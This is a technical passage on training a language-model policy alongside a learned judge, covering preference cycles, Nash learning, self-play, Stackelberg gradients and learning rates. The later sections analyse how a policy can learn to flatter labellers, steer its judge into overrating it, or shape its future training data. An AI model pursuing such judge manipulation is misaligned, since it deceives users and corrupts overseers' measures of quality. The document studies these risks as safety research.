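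Labellers can produce a cycle without any of them being inconsistent. Suppose that answers come in three styles, and that three equally large groups of labellers rank them as follows:

- conversational, then detailed, then brief;
- detailed, then brief, then conversational;
- brief, then conversational, then detailed.

Two-thirds of labellers prefer detailed to brief answers, two-thirds prefer conversational to detailed ones, and two-thirds prefer brief to conversational ones.

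When a reward model is retrained on such labels, its scores change with the policy's mix of answers. Suppose the preferred style in each pair always wins, and the policy writes 50% brief, 30% detailed and 20% conversational answers. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to pairs of these answers scores detailed 0.86 points above brief, and conversational 0.21 points below brief. If the policy moves to 20% brief, 50% detailed and 30% conversational, the refitted model scores conversational 0.86 points above detailed, even though the labellers' preferences have not changed. A reward model with more capacity would not help, since no set of scores fits a cycle.

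### The preference game

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two answers together and outputs $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)$, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. Averaging over prompts and over the answers of two policies gives the probability that one policy beats the other:

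$$\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\pi'}\big[\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)\big], \qquad \pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi').$$

This defines a game in which two players each pick a policy and their payoffs sum to 1. When both players use $\pi^*$, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The game is symmetric, so $\pi^*$ wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy.

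When the judge's preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium is a mixture of answers. Munos and colleagues give an example with three groups of people whose combined preferences are cyclic. If one group is a percentage point smaller than a third of the population, maximising a Bradley-Terry reward produces a policy that writes only one of the three answers. If that group is slightly larger than a third, the policy writes only one of the others. The equilibrium shares barely change, going from 33.3% each to 33.8%, 33.8% and 32.3%. However, the equilibrium is only as good as the judge, so a judge that prefers flattery to accuracy leads to a policy that flatters.

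The usual way to look for the equilibrium is self-play, in which the policy competes against itself. The reward for answer $y$ at step $t$ is then $\mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi_t)$, its chance of beating an answer from the current policy. This reward changes whenever the policy does, even though the judge is frozen. A fixed opponent would keep the reward function fixed, but the trained policy may beat only that opponent. In a summarisation experiment by Munos and colleagues, a policy trained to beat the starting model did so in 94% of comparisons but lost 79% of its comparisons with a self-play policy.

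### Three answer styles

The extreme case above is rock-paper-scissors: detailed beats brief, conversational beats detailed, and brief beats conversational. Let $p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ be the policy's shares of brief, detailed and conversational answers. Counting a comparison between two answers of the same style as half a win, their win rates against the current policy are

$$w = (0.45,\ 0.65,\ 0.40).$$

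A standard self-play rule, multiplicative weights, multiplies each share by $e^{\eta w_i}$ and rescales the shares to sum to one. With step size $\eta = 1$, one step gives about $(0.473, 0.347, 0.180)$. Detailed answers gain share, which will soon make conversational answers more likely to win, and then brief ones.

With infinitely small steps, each $\log p_i$ changes at the rate $w_i - \tfrac12$. The three win rates always sum to 1.5, so the sum of the logarithms stays constant, and so does the product $p_1p_2p_3$. The shares therefore move around a closed curve. With the finite step used here, the product falls from 0.0300 to 0.0295, and it falls again at every later step. The product is largest at equal shares, where it is $1/27 \approx 0.037$, so its fall means that the policy is spiralling away from the equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, the policy's distance from it grows by 4% a step,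 or about 2.4-fold over a full turn of 22 steps. At $\eta = 0.1$, a turn takes about 218 steps and increases the distance by just under 10%.

This is the same outward spiral that simultaneous updates produced in the previous section, and the Jacobian at the equilibrium again has purely imaginary eigenvalues, but here only one model is learning.

### Recurrence

*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that this behaviour is common to a family of learning rules called "follow the regularised leader", which includes multiplicative weights. Each player tracks the total past payoff of every option and favours the best ones, with a regulariser that keeps the choice from being all-or-nothing. The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, meaning one that gives every option some probability. In continuous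 time, almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, a property called Poincaré recurrence.

The proof first shows that the dynamics, written in terms of payoff differences, preserve volume, as the alternating updates in the previous section do. It then shows that a conserved quantity, which generalises the product of the shares, keeps every run within bounds. A system with both properties will, from almost every starting point, keep returning close to where it began. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System*, compare this to a mass on a frictionless spring, with distance from the equilibrium corresponding to energy.

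Strictly, a result for "almost every" start doesn't cover the case where both players begin with identical policies, as they do in self-play. This gap doesn't matter for the three styles, because the conserved product proves that the policy circles.

Without an interior equilibrium, the probability of some answers falls to zero. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that play then approaches the set of options used in at least one equilibrium, and keeps cycling within that set if it contains more than one option. Play converges only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium always uses the same option. In a preference game, this happens if one answer beats every other. Whether self-play cycles on a given prompt therefore depends on whether the judge prefers one answer to all the others. If it does, self-play settles on that answer even when the judge's preferences among the worse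 answers are cyclic.

The regulariser in these rules does not prevent cycling, because its size is fixed while the total payoffs can keep growing. A KL penalty, by contrast, pulls the policy back towards the reference at every step.

### Averages converge, but developers deploy one model

Over a full turn of the closed curve, each style's share averages exactly one-third, which is the equilibrium. But for any single policy on the curve through $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, there is a policy that writes only one style and wins 57% to 65% of comparisons against it, depending on where the run stops.

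To deploy the average, a developer would have to store every model from the run and pick one at random for each prompt. Averaging the models' weights leaves only one model to store, but it is not equivalent, because a network's output probabilities are not linear in its weights. Munos and colleagues tested two weight-averaged models, and their main method, described below, beat them in 60% and 55% of comparisons.

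Even the guarantee on averages can fail if the judge changes during the run. In *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*, Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021) study games whose payoffs vary periodically while the equilibrium stays fixed. Play still returns close to its starting point, but they construct simple cases in which average play does not converge to the equilibrium.

Getting the last iterate to converge can also take more data. According to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026), if each player sees only its own payoffs, the average's error can fall as fast as $t^{-1/2}$, but the last iterate's expected error can fall no faster than $t^{-1/3}$. At these rates, halving the error takes four times as many rounds for the average and eight times as many for the last iterate. The gap closes if each player also sees its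 opponent's moves. Self-play on text meets this condition because the training program generates both answers.

### Making the last model converge

All the main remedies make the policy change more gradually. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) divides existing algorithms into those with guarantees only for the average iterate and those whose last iterate reaches the equilibrium because they penalise each step away from the current policy.

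The simplest remedy is the KL penalty. Munos and colleagues subtract $\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from one player's payoff and the corresponding term from the other's, and they prove that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. The self-play step becomes

$$p_i \ \leftarrow\ \frac{1}{Z}\; p_i^{\,1-\eta\beta}\; p_{\mathrm{ref},i}^{\,\eta\beta}\; e^{\eta w_i}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, $\eta = 1$ and a reference that writes the three styles equally often, the first step from $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ raises the product of the shares from 0.0300 to 0.0307, so the policy moves inwards. At this step size, the penalty coefficient $\beta$ must exceed about 0.043 to overcome the outward push near the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues' Nash-MD also replaces the opponent with a blend of the current and reference policies, and its last iterate provably converges.

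In an extragradient method, the policy takes a trial step, measures win rates against the trial policy, then goes back and takes the real step using those win rates. In the example without a KL penalty, the trial step lands on $(0.473, 0.347, 0.180)$ as before. Against that policy, detailed answers win slightly less often and conversational answers more often, so the real step ends at $(0.462, 0.349, 0.189)$. The product of the three probabilities rises to 0.0304. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) combines this method with the KL penalty.

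Proximal-point methods use the win rates at the point where the step will end. They do this by solving a modified game at each step, with an added penalty for leaving the previous policy. In the example, an exact proximal step of size 1 also raises the product to 0.0304. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, solve each of these games approximately by ordinary self-play. The added penalty makes the games stable even when $\beta$ is small. For self-play alone, their convergence proof requires $\beta$ to be above a threshold, and they leave open whether this condition is necessary.

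The table lists the published bounds on the KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium to the last policy. $T$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of possible answers, and $\beta/s$ is the weight of the proximal penalty.

| Method | Bound | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$ | A separate parameter for every answer; exact win rates |
| EGPO | Shrinks by a factor $1-\eta\beta$ per step, plus a noise term | A separate parameter for every answer; $\eta \le 1/(\beta+2n+1)$ |
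| Proximal point | Shrinks by a factor $1/(1+s/2)$ per outer step, plus an error term | A sufficiently accurate solution of every inner game |

EGPO's exponential rate depends on the number of possible answers, so its advantage over Nash-MD may be smaller than it looks. With three answers and $\beta = 0.1$, the largest permitted step size halves the bound about every 49 steps. With 1,000 answers, halving it takes about 13,900 steps, and a language model can write astronomically many answers. Noise also weakens the bound. If each win rate comes from a single yes-or-no verdict, the noise term in the three-answer case is about 22, while a policy that starts from equal shares is never more than 1.1 away from the equilibrium. Reducing the noise term to 0.1 would take about 220 verdicts per answer at every step. These are worst-case bounds, and training may do much better.

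### Results with language models

Munos and colleagues compared their summarisation models using the much larger PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Nash-MD with a small amount of the reference policy mixed in beat plain self-play in 59% of comparisons and a standard RLHF model in 60%. They do not claim that Nash-MD is better than RLHF, because the two methods used different learned judges and they had not tuned the settings carefully.

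Zhou and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on safety prompts. EGPO's best checkpoint beat the reference policy in 77% of comparisons, against 73% for Nash-MD. EGPO beat Nash-MD in 53% to 56% of direct comparisons. The training judge also scored these comparisons, so the results show that EGPO optimises better for that judge's preferences, but not that its answers are better by any outside standard.

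Nash Prox, the practical version of the proximal method, replaces the inner games with a penalty for moving away from a slow-moving average of the policy's own weights. Tiapkin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model with it and had a separate 27-billion-parameter model judge its answers against those from other methods. Nash Prox beat online DPO in 53% of comparisons and online IPO, a form of plain self-play, in 56%. They discarded about 40% of the judge's verdicts because the winner changed when they swapped the order of the answers. The selected Nash Prox model used a KL penalty of 0.001, while the selected rivals used 0.01, so some of its advantage may come from being freer to move away from the reference policy.

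The language-model comparison leaves out EGPO and Nash-MD because their available implementations were too slow. On synthetic games with 100 possible answers and a small neural network as the policy, EGPO's look-ahead did not stabilise training, and Nash Prox came closest to the equilibrium. These experiments show modest gains from methods that would prevent cycling, but none shows that a language model trained by plain self-play cycles the way the three-style policy does.

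### How often judges are cyclic

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared answers from three models at a time and measured the share of instructions on which a judge's preferences fit no ranking. For GPT-4-Turbo, the rate was 4% when the three models differed clearly in quality and 8% when they were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was 21% to 23% throughout, near the 25% that coin tosses would produce. Position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, caused some of the inconsistency.

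Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. On coherence, four model judges had cyclic preferences on 0.8% to 4.1% of triples. Depending on the judge and criterion, 33% to 67% of documents had at least one cycle, but eight summaries make 56 triples, so even a low rate of cyclic triples can affect many documents. Removing the cycles from the rankings did not improve agreement with human rankings, so Gupta and Kumar interpret the cycles as sparse noise.

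Sparse noise is unlikely to make a policy cycle, because it tends to cancel out over many prompts. Sustained cycling needs a pattern that recurs across prompts, such as a general preference for detailed over brief answers, conversational over detailed ones, and brief over conversational ones. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models after averaging over instructions and both answer orders. Zhou and colleagues describe their judge as non-transitive because one method did worse than Nash-MD against the reference policy but beat Nash-MD directly. That result conflicts with a Bradley-Terry model of the three policies, but all three comparisons fit one ranking, so it isn't a cycle.

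The measured rates may still understate the problem for self-play, which compares answers from a single policy. Such answers tend to be close in quality, and GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent on close comparisons. Evidence about people is older and less direct. Tiapkin and colleagues cite studies from psychology and social choice theory, some of which find cycles in individual judgements and others in group votes, but these provide little evidence of how often labellers' preferences over language-model answers form cycles.

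### The equilibrium depends on the reference

A KL penalty stops the cycling by changing the game, so the policy converges to a different equilibrium, which satisfies

$$\pi^*_\beta(y) \ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\big(\mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi^*_\beta)/\beta\big).$$

In the three-style game, a reference that writes the styles equally often leaves the equilibrium at one-third each. Suppose instead that the reference writes 80% brief answers and 10% of each other style. The judge is the same, but the equilibrium is now:

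| $\beta$ | Brief | Detailed | Conversational |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 14% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| 0.01 | 33% | 35% | 32% |

Two developers who use the same judge but start from different models can therefore end up with different policies, even if both training runs converge fully. Reducing $\beta$ makes the final policies more similar, but it also weakens the damping and slows convergence.

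Some methods reach the equilibrium of the original game. Zhou and colleagues prove that EGPO gets within $\varepsilon$ of it in roughly $1/\varepsilon$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, if $\beta$ is small enough and the reference gives every possible answer the same probability. For text, such a reference would produce mostly gibberish. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that optimistic multiplicative weights, another look-ahead method, needs no reference and converges exponentially fast after an initial phase. The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every answer some probability, which is unlikely if some answers are plainly bad.

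The dependence on the reference is partly intentional. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies the preference game to image generators and penalises distance from the previous policy to stabilise training, and from the reference to limit reward hacking. As in ordinary RLHF, the penalty of Munos and colleagues also keeps the policy near answers that the judge compares accurately. A smaller $\beta$ brings the policy closer to the judge's own equilibrium but weakens this protection.

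## Choosing which learner leads and how fast each one moves

In ordinary co-training, each policy update treats the judge as fixed, even though the judge will soon retrain on the updated policy's answers. How much this matters depends on the order in which the two learners move and how far each moves before the other responds.

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a choice first, and the other, the follower, sees it and picks the best response. The leader can therefore choose with that response in mind. For example, a firm that announces its output first can produce more than it otherwise would, because its rival's best response is to produce less.

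Gauthier and colleagues point out that a training loop approximates such a game when the judge trains almost to convergence between policy updates. For any policy parameters $\theta$, the judge then ends up near $\phi^*(\theta)$, its best fit to the labels on that policy's answers. The policy leads and the judge follows, so the policy's full problem is

$$\max_\theta F(\theta) = J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)), \qquad \phi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\phi \mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi).$$

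Standard algorithms climb $J$ with $\phi$ held at its current value, so they ignore the judge's response.

### A judge that measures only length

A small example shows what goes wrong when we ignore it. Suppose the policy writes every answer at the same length, $\theta$ hundred words, and true quality is $U(\theta) = 4\theta - \theta^2$. Quality peaks at 4 for 200 words and falls to 0 at 400. The judge gives an answer of length $y$ the score $wy$. After each small policy update, it refits $w$ to labels equal to the true quality of the latest answers, which gives $w = U(\theta)/\theta = 4 - \theta$. The policy's objective subtracts $0.1\,\theta^2$ as a stand-in for the KL penalty.

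With $w$ held fixed, the policy's gradient is $w - 0.2\,\theta$. A policy that starts at 100 words lengthens its answers. At the best length its gradient is still 1.6, so it continues to 333 words, where quality is only 2.2. The judge scores the policy's current answers correctly throughout the run, so checking its accuracy on those answers would reveal no error. But past the best length, it wrongly predicts that longer answers would be better.

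If the policy's gradient included the refitting, the policy would maximise $F(\theta) = (4-\theta)\theta - 0.1\,\theta^2$. It would settle at 182 words, with a quality of 3.97.

### The steering term

Gauthier and colleagues derive the missing part of the gradient for any number of parameters. At the judge's best fit, the gradient of its loss is zero:

$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)) = 0.$$

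This holds for every $\theta$, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to $\theta$ is zero too. The policy affects it directly, by changing the data, and indirectly, by moving the best fit:

$$\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}\mathcal{L} + \nabla^2_{\phi\phi}\mathcal{L}\;\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -\big[\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}\mathcal{L}\big]^{-1}\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}\mathcal{L}.$$

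The chain rule then gives the full gradient of the policy's problem:

$$\nabla_\theta F = \underbrace{\nabla_\theta J}_{\text{usual policy gradient}} + \underbrace{\Big(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\phi J}_{\text{steering term}}.$$

The steering term measures how the policy's current answers change the later judge, and how that change affects the policy's reward. In the length example, one extra unit of length lowers the refitted $w$ by 1, and each unit of $w$ adds $\theta$ to the policy's reward, so the steering term is $-\theta$. With one parameter per learner, $d\phi^*/d\theta$ is the judge's coupling divided by its damping, or $c_\phi/d_\phi$ in the notation of the Jacobian test.

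The steering term vanishes for a discriminator in a zero-sum game because both learners share the objective $V$, and at the discriminator's optimum a small change in $\phi$ leaves $V$ unchanged to first order. A generator can therefore treat a fully trained discriminator as fixed for one update. A reward model has a different objective from the policy's, so a small change in its parameters can raise the policy's reward even when its own loss is at a minimum.

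### Influence functions and the effective reward

Statisticians use influence functions to measure how far a fitted model would move if one training example counted slightly more. For an answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the influence on the judge is

$$\mathcal{I}(x,y) = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi \ell(x,y;\phi^*),$$

where $\ell$ is the judge's loss on that answer and $H = \nabla^2_{\phi\phi}\mathcal{L}$ is the curvature of its total loss. An example that the judge already fits perfectly has no influence. An example that it fits badly can have a lot, especially if the rest of the data barely constrain the parameters involved.

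Gauthier and colleagues prove that $d\phi^*/d\theta$ is an average of these influences, with each answer weighted by how quickly the policy's probability of writing it changes with $\theta$. This lets them write the steering term as an ordinary policy gradient with a different reward. Following the full gradient is equivalent to training the policy on the effective reward

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_{\phi^*}(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g,\ \mathcal{I}(x,y)\big\rangle, \qquad \bar g = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi r_{\phi^*}(x,y)\big].$$

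The second term estimates how much the judge's average score for the policy's answers would rise if this answer had extra weight in the judge's training data. If the judge is trained on comparisons, the effective reward has the same form, but each answer's influence is averaged over the reference answers it is compared with.

In the length example, when the policy is stuck at 333 words, the judge scores a 400-word answer at 2.7 and a 300-word answer at 2.0. Their true qualities are 0 and 3. The effective rewards, $-0.5$ and $2.9$, put the two answers in the right order.

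If the judge can represent the labels exactly, every influence is zero, for the same reason that $c_\phi$ was zero in the Jacobian test. The steering term therefore matters most when the judge is too simple to represent the labels.

### Foresighted policy optimisation in practice

The exact steering term requires inverting a matrix with a row for every judge parameter, which is impractical for a large network. Gauthier and colleagues instead add an approximation to the reward and call the method foresighted policy optimisation. Their first version ignores $H$ and counts only the effect of an answer on its own future score. For a judge trained with squared error, the correction is proportional to

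$$-\big(r_\phi(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big\|^2.$$

The first version of the correction lowers the reward of overrated answers and raises that of underrated ones, but computing it requires the true quality $U$, which developers don't have. The second version, called lookahead, estimates the judge's error from its latest update. If retraining has just lowered an answer's score, the judge was probably overrating it, so the correction lowers its reward further.

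They tested the first version in a simulation where the policy outputs a point in ten dimensions. True quality peaks at 10 at one target point and falls off smoothly around it, and the judge is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy takes 15 gradient steps, and the judge then trains on recent samples. Under standard training, the policy first approached the target and then drifted away. With the correction, it converged close to the target across five random seeds. A judge with layers of 256 units largely eliminated the drift without any correction, as expected from the argument about influence. Keeping every past sample also helped.

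The corrected policy has an advantage in the simulation because its reward includes the true quality of each sample. The simulation shows that the correction moves the policy in the right direction, but not that a developer who doesn't know the true quality could compute the correction.

The language-model test addresses that question with Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, as the policy and a reward model with only its final layer trainable as the judge. At each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt and was trained to imitate the one with the highest reward. The judge then learned from a comparison between that answer and one from a frozen Llama-3.2-1B, and the frozen model also supplied the preference label. Afterwards, another model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the trained policies blind on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

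| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with true preferences vs standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction vs standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Correction with true preferences vs lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The lookahead result is the one that matters for practice, and it is weak. Its p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.057. All the models come from single-seed training runs. The lookahead estimate matched the direction of the judge's error on about 93% of candidate answers, so bad estimates alone don't explain the small gain.

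The "true preferences" are also unusual. They come from a frozen copy of the model that the policy started from, and they favour whichever answer has the higher probability under that model, token by token. Correcting with them therefore favours answers that the starting model would be likely to write, much as a KL penalty does. Some of the correction's 63.2% may come from staying closer to the starting model, and some from caution, since the corrected model declined several questions in the published examples and Qwen was instructed to punish confident falsehoods.

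The assumption of a single best fit requires the judge's loss to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. Gauthier and colleagues checked this at 81 points during a run of the ten-dimensional simulation, and it failed at all of them. Their approximate correction, which takes less computation, still pointed in nearly the same direction as the version with $H^{-1}$ (average cosine similarity 0.956). This supports the approximation but does not show whether the formula predicts how a non-convex judge responds to retraining. The language-model test comes closer to meeting the assumption than a full-scale system would, because a loss on comparisons is convex when only the final layer is trained.

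### When the labels are wrong

Including the judge's response in the policy's gradient is safe only if the labels are truthful. Suppose that the judge learns numerical ratings by squared error and can add a constant to all its scores at no cost. At its best fit, its errors average zero over its training data. If those data all come from the current policy, the average score of the policy's answers equals their average rating, so

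$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{rating of the policy's answers}\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The judge no longer appears in the objective, so a policy that follows the full gradient maximises the ratings themselves. If the ratings match true quality, this is what the designers want, and it removes the blind spots that a short-sighted policy exploits. But if labellers overrate flattery, the policy learns to flatter them.

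The steering term may reward flattery even where standard training would not. Suppose that the current judge scores flattering answers one point below honest ones, but labellers would rate them two points above. A standard update makes flattery rarer, so the judge picks up the labellers' preference only if enough flattering answers reach them by chance. The steering term rewards flattery straight away because the labels will raise the judge's scores for it. Gauthier and colleagues call the optimal policy self-correcting, and this description holds when the labels report true quality. Elsewhere they describe telling people what they want to hear as an optimal strategy for a policy that can lead its judge to overrate it.

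The lookahead correction has the same weakness. It extends the judge's latest change, so if new labels have begun to reward flattery, the correction rewards it more. In *Stackelberg Self-Annotation*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) protect against bad labels by training the policy on the worst-case preferences within a set distance of the observed ones. Their guarantee covers errors of limited size, but a policy that can influence its labellers may make the errors larger.

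### Incentives that training hides

Training may still exploit the benefit of shaping the judge even when the steering term is left out. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can improve their results by changing the data they will later face. It distinguishes an incentive that is present, because the behaviour would raise performance, from one that is revealed, because the algorithm would learn the behaviour. A standard policy update doesn't reveal the incentive to shape the judge, because it gives no credit for later changes in the judge.

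In one test by Krueger and colleagues, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. The agents trained only on their current reward, so they should have learned never to cooperate, and with a plain policy-gradient algorithm they almost never cooperated. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that regularly replaces the worst agents in a group with copies of the best. Many agents then learned to cooperate, although each agent's updates still used only the current reward. The outer loop had selected agents whose earlier moves had raised their later rewards.

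The incentive also appeared without an outer loop. In three of five Q-learning runs, an agent that valued only immediate reward kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Q-learning estimates the value of each move from the rewards that followed it. The agent's current move usually matched its previous one, so cooperation tended to coincide with high rewards, and Q-learning overestimated its value.

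Developers who co-train models often compare several runs and keep the one with the highest reward, which adds an outer loop around training. If each run has its own judge, this loop selects for policies whose answers trained the judge to give them inflated scores. Scoring every run with a judge that none of them helped train removes this pressure.

Krueger and colleagues tried another defence, in which agents rotate through copies of the environment so that one agent's investment benefits another. This brought behaviour close to normal in their simple tests but did not work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made recommendations more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. The equivalent in co-training would be to rotate several policies among several judges, and the recommender result is a reason not to rely on that alone.

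### Putting the reward model first

Some methods instead make the reward model the leader, as *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) does. For each setting of the reward parameters, the policy trains to its optimum, and the reward model learns to predict the labels on the resulting behaviour. The reward model's gradient includes an extra term for how a change in the reward changes the policy and therefore the data. In simulated robot-control tasks, the algorithm needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods. According to Gauthier and colleagues, STA-RLHF (Makar-Limanov and colleagues, 2024) makes the policy the leader but doesn't derive the steering term explicitly.

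The two orders give the leader different incentives. A leading policy can raise its reward by writing answers that teach the judge to score it highly. A leading reward model can lower its loss by giving rewards that make the policy's behaviour easy to predict. A perfect judge's average loss is 0.20 when labellers choose the better of two answers 95% of the time, and 0.69 when the answers are equally good. The reward model can therefore lower its loss by getting the policy to write pairs with an obvious winner, including some bad answers. The news recommender of Krueger and colleagues had a similar incentive to attract users whose clicks were easy to predict.

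In the length example, the outcome depends heavily on the leader's objective. The policy's best length against a fixed $w$ is $\theta = 5w$, so a leading judge can set the length by choosing $w$.

| Leader | Leader's objective | Length in words | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Each learner treats the other as fixed | 333 | 2.22 |
| Policy | Judge's score after refitting, minus the length cost | 182 | 3.97 |
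| Judge | Accuracy on the answers that result | 333 | 2.22 |
| Judge | True quality of the answers that result | 200 | 4.00 |

Letting the judge lead changes nothing if its objective is accuracy, because it is already perfectly accurate on 333-word answers. It would also be perfectly accurate if it scored everything at 0, since the policy would then write nothing. If its objective is true quality, the leading judge sets $w = 0.4$ and gets the best answers, although it scores them at 0.8 when their quality is 4. The framework of Chakraborty and colleagues allows true quality as the top-level objective, but the designers then need a way to measure it.

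The leader and follower can also be two policies. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) removes the reward model and has one policy respond to the other's choices, so it doesn't have to assume that preferences fit a single ranking.

### Two time scales

Changing the learning rates doesn't change a loop's fixed points, but it does affect whether training reaches them. In the length example, standard training has the same fixed point at 333 words whether the judge refits fully and the policy moves slowly, or the policy optimises fully and the judge moves slowly. If both learners optimise fully in turn, the policy's next length is $5(4-\theta)$, so each round multiplies its distance from the fixed point by $-5$ and the loop diverges. If the judge refits fully each round, the pair converges only if the policy moves less than a third of the way to its own optimum each time.

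Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, supplied the general theory, and Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, applied it to GANs. Let $a_n$ be the policy's learning rate at step $n$ and $b_n$ the judge's. The theory requires

$$\sum_n a_n = \sum_n b_n = \infty, \qquad \sum_n a_n^2 < \infty,\quad \sum_n b_n^2 < \infty, \qquad \frac{a_n}{b_n} \to 0.$$

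The infinite sums let each learner move any distance. The finite sums of squares make the steps shrink fast enough for random errors in the gradients to average out. The last condition makes the policy keep slowing down relative to the judge, so that the judge trains against an almost stationary policy and the policy trains against a judge that has almost caught up. For example, $a_n = n^{-0.9}$ and $b_n = n^{-0.6}$ satisfy all the conditions. With these choices, the judge's rate is 8 times the policy's after 1,000 steps and 63 times after a million.

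Under four further conditions, the pair converges with probability 1:

- For each fixed policy, the judge's training settles at a best response, which changes smoothly as the policy changes.
- The policy settles when it trains against that best response.
- The gradient errors average zero and have limited variance.
- The parameters of both learners stay bounded.

Borkar's original theorem requires the learners to settle from any starting point. Heusel and colleagues use a later version that needs this only within a region around the solution, which suits neural networks better but covers only runs that stay in the region. With equal learning rates, the theory guarantees only that the pair keeps returning to a possibly very large neighbourhood of the solution.

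The theorem doesn't guarantee a good end point, and the length example would still converge to 333 words. It also assumes learning rates that shrink towards zero over an endless run. In practice, Heusel and colleagues looked for a pair of learning rates at which the discriminator could keep up with the generator, and this improved GANs on four image data sets and one text benchmark. They warn that the ratio of learning rates is only a rough guide, because steps of equal size can disturb the other learner by very different amounts, depending on which learner takes them. The discriminator may therefore sometimes keep up even when the generator has the higher learning rate.

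### What a faster judge can fix

The Jacobian test shows which problems speed can solve. If the judge learns $k$ times as fast as the policy, its row of the Jacobian grows by a factor of $k$, and the two conditions for convergence become

$$d_\theta + k\,d_\phi > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad d_\theta\,d_\phi > c_\theta\,c_\phi.$$

A faster judge can satisfy the first condition when the policy is unstable by itself ($d_\theta < 0$) but the judge is damped. The second condition doesn't contain $k$, so changing the judge's speed can't satisfy it. It fails when the learners reinforce each other, as in the earlier example of a judge that values length more as the policy gets wordier. With that example's values and a policy learning rate of 0.1, the pair's distance from the fixed point doubles about every 124 steps when both learn at the same speed, every 76 steps when the judge is ten times faster,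 and every 468 steps when it is ten times slower.

A faster judge doesn't help the Dirac-GAN either, because neither learner has any damping for $k$ to multiply. As Mescheder and colleagues explain, the example violates the first of the four conditions above. While the policy is away from the data, a steeper slope always improves the judge's objective, so the judge has no best response to settle at. A gradient penalty gives it one, and a faster judge then helps. In the earlier example with a penalty of 0.2, each step multiplies the distance to the fixed point by about 0.91 instead of 0.991 when the judge is ten times as fast.

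### Matching the judge's speed to its labels

How quickly the judge should follow depends on where its labels come from. Let $e$ be the number of points by which it overrates the policy's current style. In each round, the judge moves a fraction $\rho$ of the way towards its new labels. A share $q$ of these are truthful labels from outside the loop. The rest are the policy's own verdicts, which repeat the judge's current score and add a small bias $b$. Then

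$$e_{t+1} = e_t + \rho\,\big[(1-q)\,b - q\,e_t\big].$$

If every label comes from outside, the judge's error shrinks by the fraction $\rho$ each round, so a faster judge is better. If every label comes from the policy, the error grows by $\rho b$ each round without limit. With a bias of 0.1, 100 rounds add 1 point to the judge's overrating of the style if it moves 10% of the way each round, and 0.1 points if it moves 1%. When a tenth of the labels come from outside, the error settles at 0.9 points, nine times the bias, whatever the judge's speed.

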